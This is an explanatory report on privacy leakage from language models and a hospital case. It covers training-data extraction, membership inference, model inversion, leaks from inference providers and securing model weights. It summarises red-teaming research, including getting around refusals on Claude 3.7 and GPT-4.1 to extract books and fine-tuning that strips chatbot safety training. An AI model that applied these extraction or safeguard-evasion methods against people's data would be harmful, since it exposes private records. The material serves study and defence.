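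When someone asks OpenAI to delete their information, OpenAI uses a blocklist to keep it out of ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of future training data, but does not delete it from the model. The blocklist does not change the model's weights, so it would not stop someone who had stolen them from extracting the information. OpenAI takes these steps only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking, which is often impossible for someone with a common name.

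OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made several changes. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, adopted formal retention rules, and used the masking tool for its current models. It also promised clearer notices, including a warning to people who use ChatGPT without an account that their chats may be reviewed and used for training. The regulators did not test the newer models, so the evidence that these contain much less personal information is OpenAI's own description.

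The federal regulator declared the matter conditionally resolved. Alberta and British Columbia did not, because they concluded that OpenAI cannot obtain the consent their laws require for scraped data. Quebec considered the problems with consent and retention unresolved.

### Data around the model

A model's weights change only during training, not when it answers a question. When a doctor pastes a patient's notes into the hospital's chatbot, the notes enter the weights only if someone later trains on them, but they may still be in several other parts of the system.

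| Where the data are | How they get there | How they can leak | How the hospital can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Through the model's answers, or a stolen model file | No simple method for a single record |
| Prompt being processed | A user or application sends it | Someone reads it on the way or on the server | The system discards it after answering, unless it keeps a log |
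| Logs of prompts and answers | The service records them | An intruder or employee reads them | Erase the entries and their backups |
| Retrieval database, which the application searches for passages to add to a prompt | Staff load documents into it | A user receives a passage they have no right to see | Erase the document and its index entries |
| Agent memory, the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions | The agent writes them while working | The agent repeats them in the wrong conversation | Erase the notes |

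A user often can't tell these sources apart. If the chatbot prints a patient's address, it may have memorised the address, found it in a retrieved letter or read it in an old note. An engineer can disconnect the database and the memory and ask again. If the right address still appears and wasn't in the prompt, the weights are the likely source.

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used canaries, unique made-up strings, to trace which scrapers supply which language models. They note that chatbots use scraped web text both in pre-training and when they look something up to answer a question. A canary in an answer therefore shows that the text reached the chatbot, but not that it is in the model's weights.

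Data stored outside a model's weights are easier to delete than data in them, but training can copy data into the weights. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its chat logs and later erases the logs, the weights may still hold parts of them.

### Two million baited prompts

Data can leak even if a model hasn't memorized it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dragos put canaries in two million prompts and found that intruders had broken into three AI providers.

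The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The bait consisted of Amazon cloud keys, passwords, web addresses and server names that existed nowhere else (Cornelißen, *Dragos*, 2026). According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the keys belonged to an empty account, so a login did no damage but let the researchers identify which prompt someone had read.

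The three companies were inference providers, which run models for others. None knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. Resellers between the customer and the provider had also read prompts, and some prompts had gone to companies that should not have received them.

This happened even to requests marked for "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Some providers ignored the setting. Even a provider that follows it has to read a prompt to answer it, and an intruder on its server can copy the text then.

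OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such providers, removed three of the providers in November. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified customers who might be affected. By 1 December it had not named the three providers.

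The weights are a very unlikely source for these leaks, because each canary was unique and a provider that only runs a model does not train it on the prompts. The thieves could have read the prompts even if the model had memorised nothing. The count of three is a minimum, since the method detects only people who try to use the bait. It would miss an intruder who copied prompts for their medical details and ignored the keys.

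## How does training data come out in a model's outputs?

Training data can come out of a model by accident during ordinary use, which Lemley and Cooper call regurgitation, or because someone is trying to get it out, which they call extraction. A hospital's chatbot regurgitates training data if a nurse asks it to draft a discharge letter and the draft contains two sentences from another patient's letter. Someone who types in the first half of a letter to see whether the chatbot will supply the second half is trying to extract it.

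Nearly all the measurements concern extraction. They show what comes out when someone tries hard to obtain training data, and the rate in normal use may be much lower. Lemley and Cooper say that researchers seldom study regurgitation and poorly understand how often it happens. This gap matters for a hospital, because its staff may use the chatbot thousands of times for routine work and cannot easily tell when a fluent sentence came from a real letter.

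### Starting from known text

Extraction methods differ in how much a person has to know beforehand. In the standard test, the tester already has the training document. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The test usually uses greedy decoding, so each passage either passes or fails. Both academics and developers use the test, and Cooper and colleagues cite the reports that accompanied Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini models as examples of its use by developers.

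Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) derived the figure of 50 tokens empirically in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They looked for overlaps between a large training dataset and news articles written after the dataset was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

Earlier studies found that many language models could complete about 1% of their training data when given roughly 50 tokens of context. Nasr and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what an outsider could extract, since an outsider will rarely have the start of a training passage without the rest. The limit isn't strict, because greedy decoding misses passages that repeated sampling would produce.

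The test also works badly on chatbots, which are later trained to answer a message rather than continue it. Cooper notes that such models don't tend to emit training data under the standard procedure. A chatbot's low score may therefore reflect its conversational training rather than how much training data its weights hold.

Another method uses the whole target text to search for a prompt that makes the model output it, and counts a success if the prompt is shorter than the target. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. They then got the same model to produce a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Success with this method is therefore no evidence that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though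 it may well have.

### Starting with no known text

An outsider without any of the training data has to find prompts that make the model output memorised text, then recognise that text among the model's other outputs. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with short snippets of web text and searched for the outputs on Google by hand. According to Nasr and colleagues, this confirmed about 600 memorised sequences, or roughly 0.00001% of the training data. Tests using text known to be in the training data gave far higher figures, and by 2023 Carlini's group had used them to show that memorisation increases with model size and with how often the text is repeated in the training data.

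Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the 2021 attack's prompts were poor or whether most of the training data it extracted had gone unrecognised. They used nine open models with public training data so that a computer could check the output. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens, then searched its training data for every 50-token stretch of the output. To make the search fast, they built a sorted index of the training data, which a program can search the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

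Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from its training data. The prompts were the same kind used in 2021, so the earlier attack had fallen short mainly because it did not recognize training data in the outputs. The counts somewhat overstate the number of separate passages because the sequences overlap, so a copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them.

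Memorised sequences appeared at rates of 0.16% to 1.4%, depending on the model. These rates give some indication of how often models copy training data when nobody is trying to extract a particular text. However, the prompts were random pieces of Wikipedia text, which are not normal requests, and the models had no chatbot training.

A short test can give a misleading estimate of how much memorised text a model can produce. After a billion tokens of output, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights had produced more distinct memorised sequences than GPT-Neo, which has 6 billion. With much more output, Pythia began to repeat itself and GPT-Neo overtook it. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text from GPT-Neo, they recovered over 30 million sequences, up from about 590,000. They considered estimating the total as ecologists count fish, by marking a first catch and seeing how many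 marked fish turn up in a second. But this method gives too low a figure for a language model, because some sequences are much more likely to appear than others and so keep recurring.

Nasr and colleagues found an attack that extracts training data from ChatGPT, which had seemed to emit almost none. The attack made ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce ordinary web text. The model then emitted training data 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which they confirmed by matching the outputs against nine terabytes of public web text. They estimated that further queries could yield over ten times as much. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tested. They told OpenAI about it in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

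A later version of this work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo a chatbot's safety training and recover thousands of training examples. One fine-tunes ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, and Cooper recalls that it brought out pieces of *New York Times* articles. That text was not in the fine-tuning data, so it had to be in the weights already. Chatbot training had made the model much less likely to output memorised text, but had not removed that text from the weights.

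These attacks were hit and miss, and Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that would predict when they succeed. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two tokens. In Llama 2 70B, a sustained rise in entropy preceded memorised text. The rise was usually smaller or shorter when the model produced gibberish or kept following its instructions. Memorised text seemed to appear only after high uncertainty, though high uncertainty did not always lead to it.

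Ko and colleagues then optimised prompts to keep the model uncertain, and tried 500 on each model. Up to 22.2% of Llama 2 70B's responses contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from public training datasets. The rate reached 18.8% for the chatbot version of Llama 3 70B and 10.6% for that of Llama 3.1 8B, after the researchers weakened both models' safety training by fine-tuning. An earlier fine-tuning attack reached only 2.8% and 1.0% on these two models when it also had no training data to work from.

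The method needs white-box access, so it applies to a downloaded or stolen model and not directly to a commercial chatbot. The attacker also can't choose which memorised text the model outputs. One such text in the study was the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", which appears on many websites. Even if a fifth of a model's responses contain well-known texts like this, they may reveal very little about any private person.

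### Whole books from commercial chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract entire books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose thirteen books, eleven of which were still in copyright in the United States. Most of the thirteen were books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily, so extraction was more likely to succeed.

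The method needs very little known text. The researchers gave the model part of a book's opening, usually from the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the response contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the rest of that opening, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied from the start, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1.

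They measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in long passages and in the right order:

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the length of the book in words and m is the number of matched words. To calculate m, a program finds runs of identical words in the book and the output. It joins neighbouring runs when the gap between them is at most two words, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words. The program never counts words in the gaps.

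This measure is strict. GPT-4.1 scored zero when it wrote its own version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, even though that version had the right characters and much of the plot. The measure also misses passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the requests to continue, but not the work of getting past the safeguards.

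| Model | Safeguards circumvented first | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

The 4.0% of the book recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter of the books and repeated requests that the model had refused. The low figure therefore partly reflects GPT-4.1's refusals and doesn't establish that the model memorised less of the book than the others did.

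Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32% of three other books. But most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% of the book or less. With *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012, none of the four models got past the opening. The same happened with a control novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced was about 3,700 words.

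Ahmed and colleagues mostly report a single run for each book and model, and tuned the settings separately for each model to get as much text as possible. They warn against using the results to rank the models. They told the four companies about the method in September 2025, and 90 days later it still worked on some systems. Newer models have since superseded all four models, so the figures show what got past the safeguards in 2025 and may not hold for current chatbots.

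### Giving the model more help

A tester who has the full text can use a second model to help the first reproduce it. *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a summary of a passage, its characters and its first sentence, and asked for the rest. A second model compared the attempt with the original and described what was missing or wrong, without quoting it. The first model then tried again, for up to five rounds. Because the method requires the original text, it is more useful to an author checking whether a model has memorised a book than to someone trying to steal it.

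Duarte and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much two texts share the same words in the same order, even with other words in between. On 15 copyrighted books, their method averaged 0.46 across four models, compared with 0.26 for the best earlier method. Somewhat more than half of the gain came from getting past refusals, and the rest came from the feedback. The method scored 0.62 on public-domain books and 0.41 on 20 research papers.

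A good paraphrase can also score high on ROUGE-L, so the count of near-exact passages is better evidence. Claude 3.7 produced about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens from the first *Harry Potter* book, with at most five errors each. The best of the simpler methods produced 75. On five books published after the models' training, no model produced more than one such passage per book, so the wording did not simply come from the feedback.

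Fine-tuning can also bring out text from earlier training, but the size of the effect is disputed. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of other books and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper criticised the paper for counting matches of only five words.

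Cooper's other objection is that the summaries may supply much of the matching text. If a summary says that Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh, a model writing the scene can happen to use the book's exact phrase. The procedure also makes 100 attempts at every excerpt, producing about 100 times the length of the book. Someone would also need the book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that the experiments cost at least $11,500 for one of the three models.

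A revised version of the paper breaks the matches down by length, and the results support much of this criticism. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on one author and tested them on others, the matches covered 49% of a book on average. But 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Counting only these long matches reduces the average to roughly 3% of a book.

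Some books are exceptions. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of 50 words or more, and the longest unbroken passage from any book exceeded 460 words. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of undiscovered memorisation. Fine-tuning a model on the hospital's own letters could therefore also make text from the model's earlier training easier to extract.

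### Email addresses and phone numbers

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) measured the extraction of real personal data. A diffusion language model starts with a text in which some or all of the tokens are blank and fills in the blanks over a series of steps, in any order, not just left to right. It can therefore use the words after a gap as well as those before it.

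Researchers fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, in five passes. They then hid parts of the emails and asked the models to restore them. When LLaDA was given only the beginning of an extract, it recovered 1.95% of the hidden email addresses. When it was given the same number of tokens split between the beginning and the end, it recovered 6.33%. The standard test provides only the beginning, so it would have missed most of these addresses.

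They also tried hiding only the address or phone number. An attacker would be in this position with a redacted copy of the training data, for example if a court had ordered its release with the personal details blacked out. If the hospital shared redacted discharge letters with outside researchers, someone with access to the fine-tuned model could try to fill in the gaps.

| Model | Email addresses recovered exactly | Phone numbers recovered exactly |
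|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| LLaDA after fine-tuning | 40.5% | 28.9% |
| Dream before fine-tuning | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Dream after fine-tuning | 10.8% | 35.8% |

An address or phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the usual length rule cannot show that a model memorised it. The evidence here comes from comparing the model with the same model before fine-tuning. A model might guess an Enron address from the employee's name, but it should have guessed almost as well before fine-tuning on the emails.

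Near misses are also useful to an attacker, who could try out the remaining possibilities. If up to two wrong tokens are allowed, LLaDA's figures rise to 47.3% for addresses and 41.3% for phone numbers. But many of the details a model supplies are wrong. In the test with both ends of the extract visible, only 28% of the email addresses LLaDA produced were in the training data, and the output doesn't show which ones.

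Ordinary models are no safer. After the same fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B, which writes from left to right, recovered 35.9% of the addresses when it saw only the text before them. It recovered 49.9% when the researchers generated 16 candidates and picked the one that best fitted the text that followed.

Diffusion models can leak training data in a way that left-to-right models largely cannot, by reconstructing a question from its answer. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, on pairs of user questions and chatbot answers. Given only the answers, LLaDA restored 3.4% of the questions exactly and Dream restored 1.8%. A patient's question may well be more sensitive than the answer to it. This method recovers only questions in the training data, so a hospital that never trains on its staff's chats does not face this risk from those chats.

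### From famous books to one patient

The results on books are weak evidence about the chance of extracting a record that appears only once in the training data of a large general model. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorised, and even so they usually recovered a tenth or less of each book. The web holds many copies and quotations of a famous novel, and Duarte and colleagues found a weak tendency for models to reproduce books with higher sales more completely. A person's illness, by contrast, may be mentioned in only one forum post. An attack that starts with no known text is also more likely to extract a widely copied text, such as a psalm, than that post.

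Text that appears only once in the training data may still be copied. The Comma model copied some passages whose opening appeared only once in its training data, although near-copies may have contributed. Even if the chance of exposing any one person's information is tiny, many people can be exposed if the training data mention hundreds of millions of them.

Private facts are also much shorter than books. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token string comes out in 35% of attempts, far more often than a 50-token string. An extract that a copyright researcher would discard as too short could contain a full name and a diagnosis. An attacker who knows the patient may be able to supply most of the surrounding letter, as in the Enron test.

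But short facts are hard to verify. If the chatbot says that a certain man has diabetes, a stranger can't tell without another source whether it memorised his letter or just named a common disease. A relative or an employer may already know enough to recognise a correct answer, and a false answer could also harm the man.

For the hospital's own chatbot, the Enron experiment is a much better guide than *Harry Potter*. It used a similar number of documents, and the model trained on them several times and had plenty of capacity for them. Noor and colleagues' experiment with planted addresses and phone numbers supports the same conclusion. Neither experiment measures the risk for a detail that appears exactly once in the training data. The Enron models trained on every email five times, and many addresses probably recur across a company's emails.

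None of these experiments measured the extraction of working passwords or access keys. Unlike a diagnosis, a long random key is practically impossible for a model to guess, so a model that outputs one must have memorised it or copied it from the prompt. The attacker can also check the key by trying to log in. Extraction of credentials is worth testing because some public datasets contain thousands of live ones, but models may reveal them at a quite different rate from email addresses.

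The hospital can test for leaks before release instead of inferring its risk from Enron. It can blank out the names, dates and diagnoses in a sample of its letters and compare how many the original and fine-tuned models restore. If the fine-tuned model restores far more, the hospital's training has created a leak. A small difference is less conclusive, because an attacker may find better prompts than the hospital did.

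## What else can be inferred, and what does a copy of the weights add?

Someone who cannot extract the text of a letter from a model may still be able to tell whether the letter was in its training data. This test, called membership inference, starts with a complete record, or a good guess at one, and gives a yes-or-no answer.

Whether a record was in a model's training data can be sensitive even when the record itself is not. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that a person has the disease being studied. Suppose an insurer holds an applicant's age, weight and blood results from a routine check. If the insurer finds that this record was in the training data of a model built only on cancer patients, it learns a diagnosis that the record does not contain.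 If a debt-advice service trains a model on its clients' files, membership inference could reveal who its clients are.

### Comparing a record's score with and without training

The simplest method flags a record as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is low. But records that are easy to predict can have a low loss even if they were not in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on an image classifier, and it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. However, only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, compared with the 50% expected from picking images at random.

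Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, compares the loss with what is normal for that particular record. Suppose a tester wants to know whether Mrs Novak's discharge letter was among the hospital's 10,000. The tester collects similar letters and trains 128 reference models, each on a random half of the collection, so that about half of the models train on Mrs Novak's letter. The tester then measures every model's loss on the letter. Say it averages 1.9 per token for models that trained on the letter and 2.2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The hospital's chatbot has a loss of 1.95. The tester treats each group's losses as a bell curve and calculates

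Λ = p(loss | letter in training) / p(loss | letter not in training)

Here Λ is about 20, so a loss of 1.95 is about 20 times as likely if the letter was in the training data as if it was not. The tester flags the letter if Λ exceeds a threshold, which has to be high enough that letters outside the training data are rarely flagged.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds the tester started with by 20. If only one in 100 candidate letters was in the training data, a letter with this ratio has about a 17% chance of having been in it. The ratio alone therefore does not mean that the letter was probably in the data.

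The same thing happens when someone screens a long list. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, and the test flags 5% of the members (its true-positive rate) and 0.1% of the non-members (its false-positive rate). It produces 5 correct flags and about 10 false ones. The table shows how much the result depends on the share of members and the false-positive rate.

| Members among 10,000 candidates | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
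|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 5 | about 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 250 | 5 | 98% |

Researchers often test attacks on an even mix of members and non-members, as in the bottom row, but a real attacker is more likely to face a mix like those in the rows above. Jebreel and Sánchez re-tested LiRA with members making up at most 10% of the candidates. They also trained the target models with standard precautions against overfitting and made the attacker set the threshold without seeing the target's training data. The share of flags that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to much less. When they retrained the models, the attack flagged quite different records. Their experiments used images and shopping records, so little can be inferred about text from the exact figures, but the same arithmetic applies to text.

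Average accuracy can also understate the danger. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else with one that has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful in practice, so they recommend reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate.

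### The dispute over benchmarks

For some years, papers reported good results for membership inference on large language models. Many of them used a benchmark called WikiMIA, which treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The two groups differ in much more than membership, because the newer articles mention more recent events and use newer vocabulary.

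*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that a simple classifier that looked only at which words an article contained, and never used the language model, outperformed the published attacks. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this classifier found 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false-positive rate. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) checked six datasets assembled after a model's release and found strong differences between members and non-members in all of them. An attacker can use an article's date to infer whether it was in the training data, but that doesn't require the model.

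Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from the order of a model's training data. They took a version of the model saved partway through training and counted text already used in training as members and text still to come as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should be alike, and classifiers without access to the model could not tell them apart. None of the six published attacks did significantly better than chance overall on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

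Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got somewhat better results with 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best attacks averaged 0.68. One of these compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. It reached 0.78 on mid-training data but only 0.59 on pre-training data. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of data, since curated maths problems were much easier to detect than anything else.

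*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two plausible reasons why these attacks do so poorly: a model trained on a huge dataset in a single pass may retain little trace of most texts, and texts in the training data overlap so much with texts outside it that the distinction blurs. If a news report is in the training data and a slightly edited version is not, it is hard to say whether the edited version should count as part of it.

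### What a single reading leaves behind

Stronger attacks do detect membership, though usually only weakly. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights so that they could run LiRA properly. For models trained once on the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It reached 0.753 for a model trained once on a smaller dataset of about a million texts. When they trained one model on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

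Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's official training with their own documents inserted. They matched the documents in pairs, and a coin flip decided which one of each pair to insert. Their reference was the developer's original run, which used the same data without the insertions.

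Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The effect is clear across 4,832 pairs but is seldom enough to identify a single document. With one threshold for all kinds of text, and a better reference than any real attacker would have, the attack found 3.8% of members (documents in the training data) at a 1% false-positive rate. If members make up 0.2% of the candidates, more than 99% of the documents it flags would not be members.

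Training also made scientific papers that the researchers had held out of the training data about 4% more probable per token, presumably because the model had trained on similar papers. Including a paper in the training data added only about another 2%. This could easily mislead someone testing the hospital's chatbot, because if the hospital trained it on cardiology letters, a cardiology letter from another hospital would also become more probable.

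Repetition makes individual detection much easier. The share of papers detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one reading to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each repetition level above one. Short, formulaic texts were also easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange after a single reading.

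It is also much easier to show that a model was trained on a collection. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detection took 87 pairs when the reference was one that an outsider could have, the public version of the model from before this stage.

A publisher who suspects a company of using its archive has no pairs assigned by coin flip before training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that the publisher therefore cannot prove its claim. To know the false-positive rate, the publisher would need texts that could equally well have been in the training data but were not, and texts collected afterwards usually differ in some way. Better attacks would not solve this. An organisation that wants to be able to prove such use later should set aside randomly chosen texts, or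 plant canaries, before it publishes anything.

### Fine-tuned models and extraction

Membership inference works better on fine-tuned models, which are often trained on a small dataset for several passes. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) tested three such models on two medical datasets. One version of its attack found 7% to 54% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the model and dataset. A classifier that used only the words found about 1%, so the datasets did not have WikiMIA's flaw.

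Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) found in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* that membership tests barely help with extraction when used to pick real training text out of a model's guesses. They gave the model GPT-Neo the first half of each of 1,000 passages from its training data, generated 20 candidates for each second half, and ranked them. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability gave the right one for 50.8% of the passages, and the best of ten membership scores raised this to 51.0%. Nearly half of the top choices were still wrong, even though the benchmark's makers had selected the passages as fairly easy to extract.

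A text can also be detectable as training data without being extractable. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, of which 713 were. Extracting the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Another experiment by Al Sahili and colleagues is more worrying for the hospital. They fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails containing phone numbers, then gave each model the text before a number. The models reproduced 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers whose emails appeared only once in the fine-tuning data. Some of those numbers may have appeared in other emails, so the rate for details that appear only once could be lower. The models' probabilities also predicted well which numbers were correct, with an AUC of about 0.91. An attacker who can see these probabilities may therefore be able to discard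 many false answers.

### Reconstructing a person's features

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer features of the people or things the model describes. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced it in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), using a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, based on a patient's genes and background. They showed that an attacker with the model and some information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers.

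Attribute inference means working out one unknown detail about a person from the details already known. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age, height and actual dose, which is 3 milligrams a day. The attacker runs the model once for each of three possible versions of a gene, and it recommends 6, 4.5 and 3.1 milligrams. The last figure is closest to his actual dose, so he probably has the third version, unless it is very rare.

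With images, the attacker can start from random noise and adjust it until a face-recognition model confidently labels it as a certain person. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) explains that an attacker with white-box access can use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only labels or confidence scores but can use a second model that generates realistic images. This sometimes works better than a comparable white-box attack. Some of the realism comes from the second model, so a realistic face may not accurately depict the person.

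Researchers use the term loosely. Carlini and colleagues use it only for recovering the general features of a category, while Wang and Luan also use it for reconstructing single records. The distinction matters less for face recognition, where each category is one person, so its general features amount to a portrait.

Many attribute inferences have little to do with the training data. The link between genes and warfarin doses is a medical fact, so it would allow the same guess about someone who was never in the data. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation? (2022)* compared several attacks with imputation, the statistical practice of filling in a missing value from the other values. On census and hospital data, attacks with black-box access did no better than imputation in most cases.

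The comparison used in LiRA can tell the two apart. If a model trained without the man's record guesses equally well, the guess comes from general statistics, and deleting the record would not protect him. If the guess is much better with his record in the data, the model is leaking something about him in particular. Either kind of correct guess may upset him just as much, but the hospital could have prevented only the leak by leaving his record out.

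### What a copy of the weights adds

The main advantages of having a copy of the weights are practical. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, white-box membership inference attacks, which use the weights, have been only marginally better than black-box ones, because the loss is the best single clue to membership and an outsider can often get it from the outputs.

An attacker with the weights can compute the exact probability the model gives to any text, which many chatbots do not reveal. An attacker who stole the hospital's model could enter the opening of a letter with a patient's name and compute the probability of each diagnosis on a long list, then repeat this with the publicly available model that the hospital started from. A diagnosis that was much more probable in the hospital's model than in the original for this patient's name, but not for other names, would be a strong lead.

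A thief who has the weights can query the model with no limit or usage log, and so can obtain even a text that appears only once in 100,000 attempts. That text would be fairly safe if the model were available only through a login with a daily limit. The thief can also avoid the filters that check a chatbot's answers, because these are separate programs that the thief does not have to run. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the weights, but further fine-tuning can weaken it.

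The hospital cannot recall a copy of the weights. When OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, outsiders lost access because the models ran on its own servers, but retiring a model does not affect copies held elsewhere. Extraction methods also keep improving, as Nasr and colleagues showed, so attackers may be able to extract more data in five years from a copy that seems harmless today.

For a patient whose details are in the weights, it makes little difference whether a thief copied the file or the hospital published it, because strangers receive whatever the weights retain either way. Publication usually reaches more people, but it lets the hospital test the model first. A hospital that would never publish its letters should therefore check what a model trained on them retains before sharing it.

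This applies even if the hospital shares only part of the model. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The resulting file is often well under a gigabyte and may look like a minor add-on, but anyone who combines it with the public model has the complete fine-tuned model, including the phone numbers it contains.

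### How well companies protect weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a framework with five security levels, each matched to attackers of a certain capability. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). They consider weights easier to protect, because a company can keep them on a few central servers, whereas know-how is also in documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief who has the weights can also learn some of the techniques that went into them.

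Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think leading AI developers may already have most of the measures in the two lowest levels for know-how, which are close to normal good practice. The third level adds protection against organised criminals and disloyal employees. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

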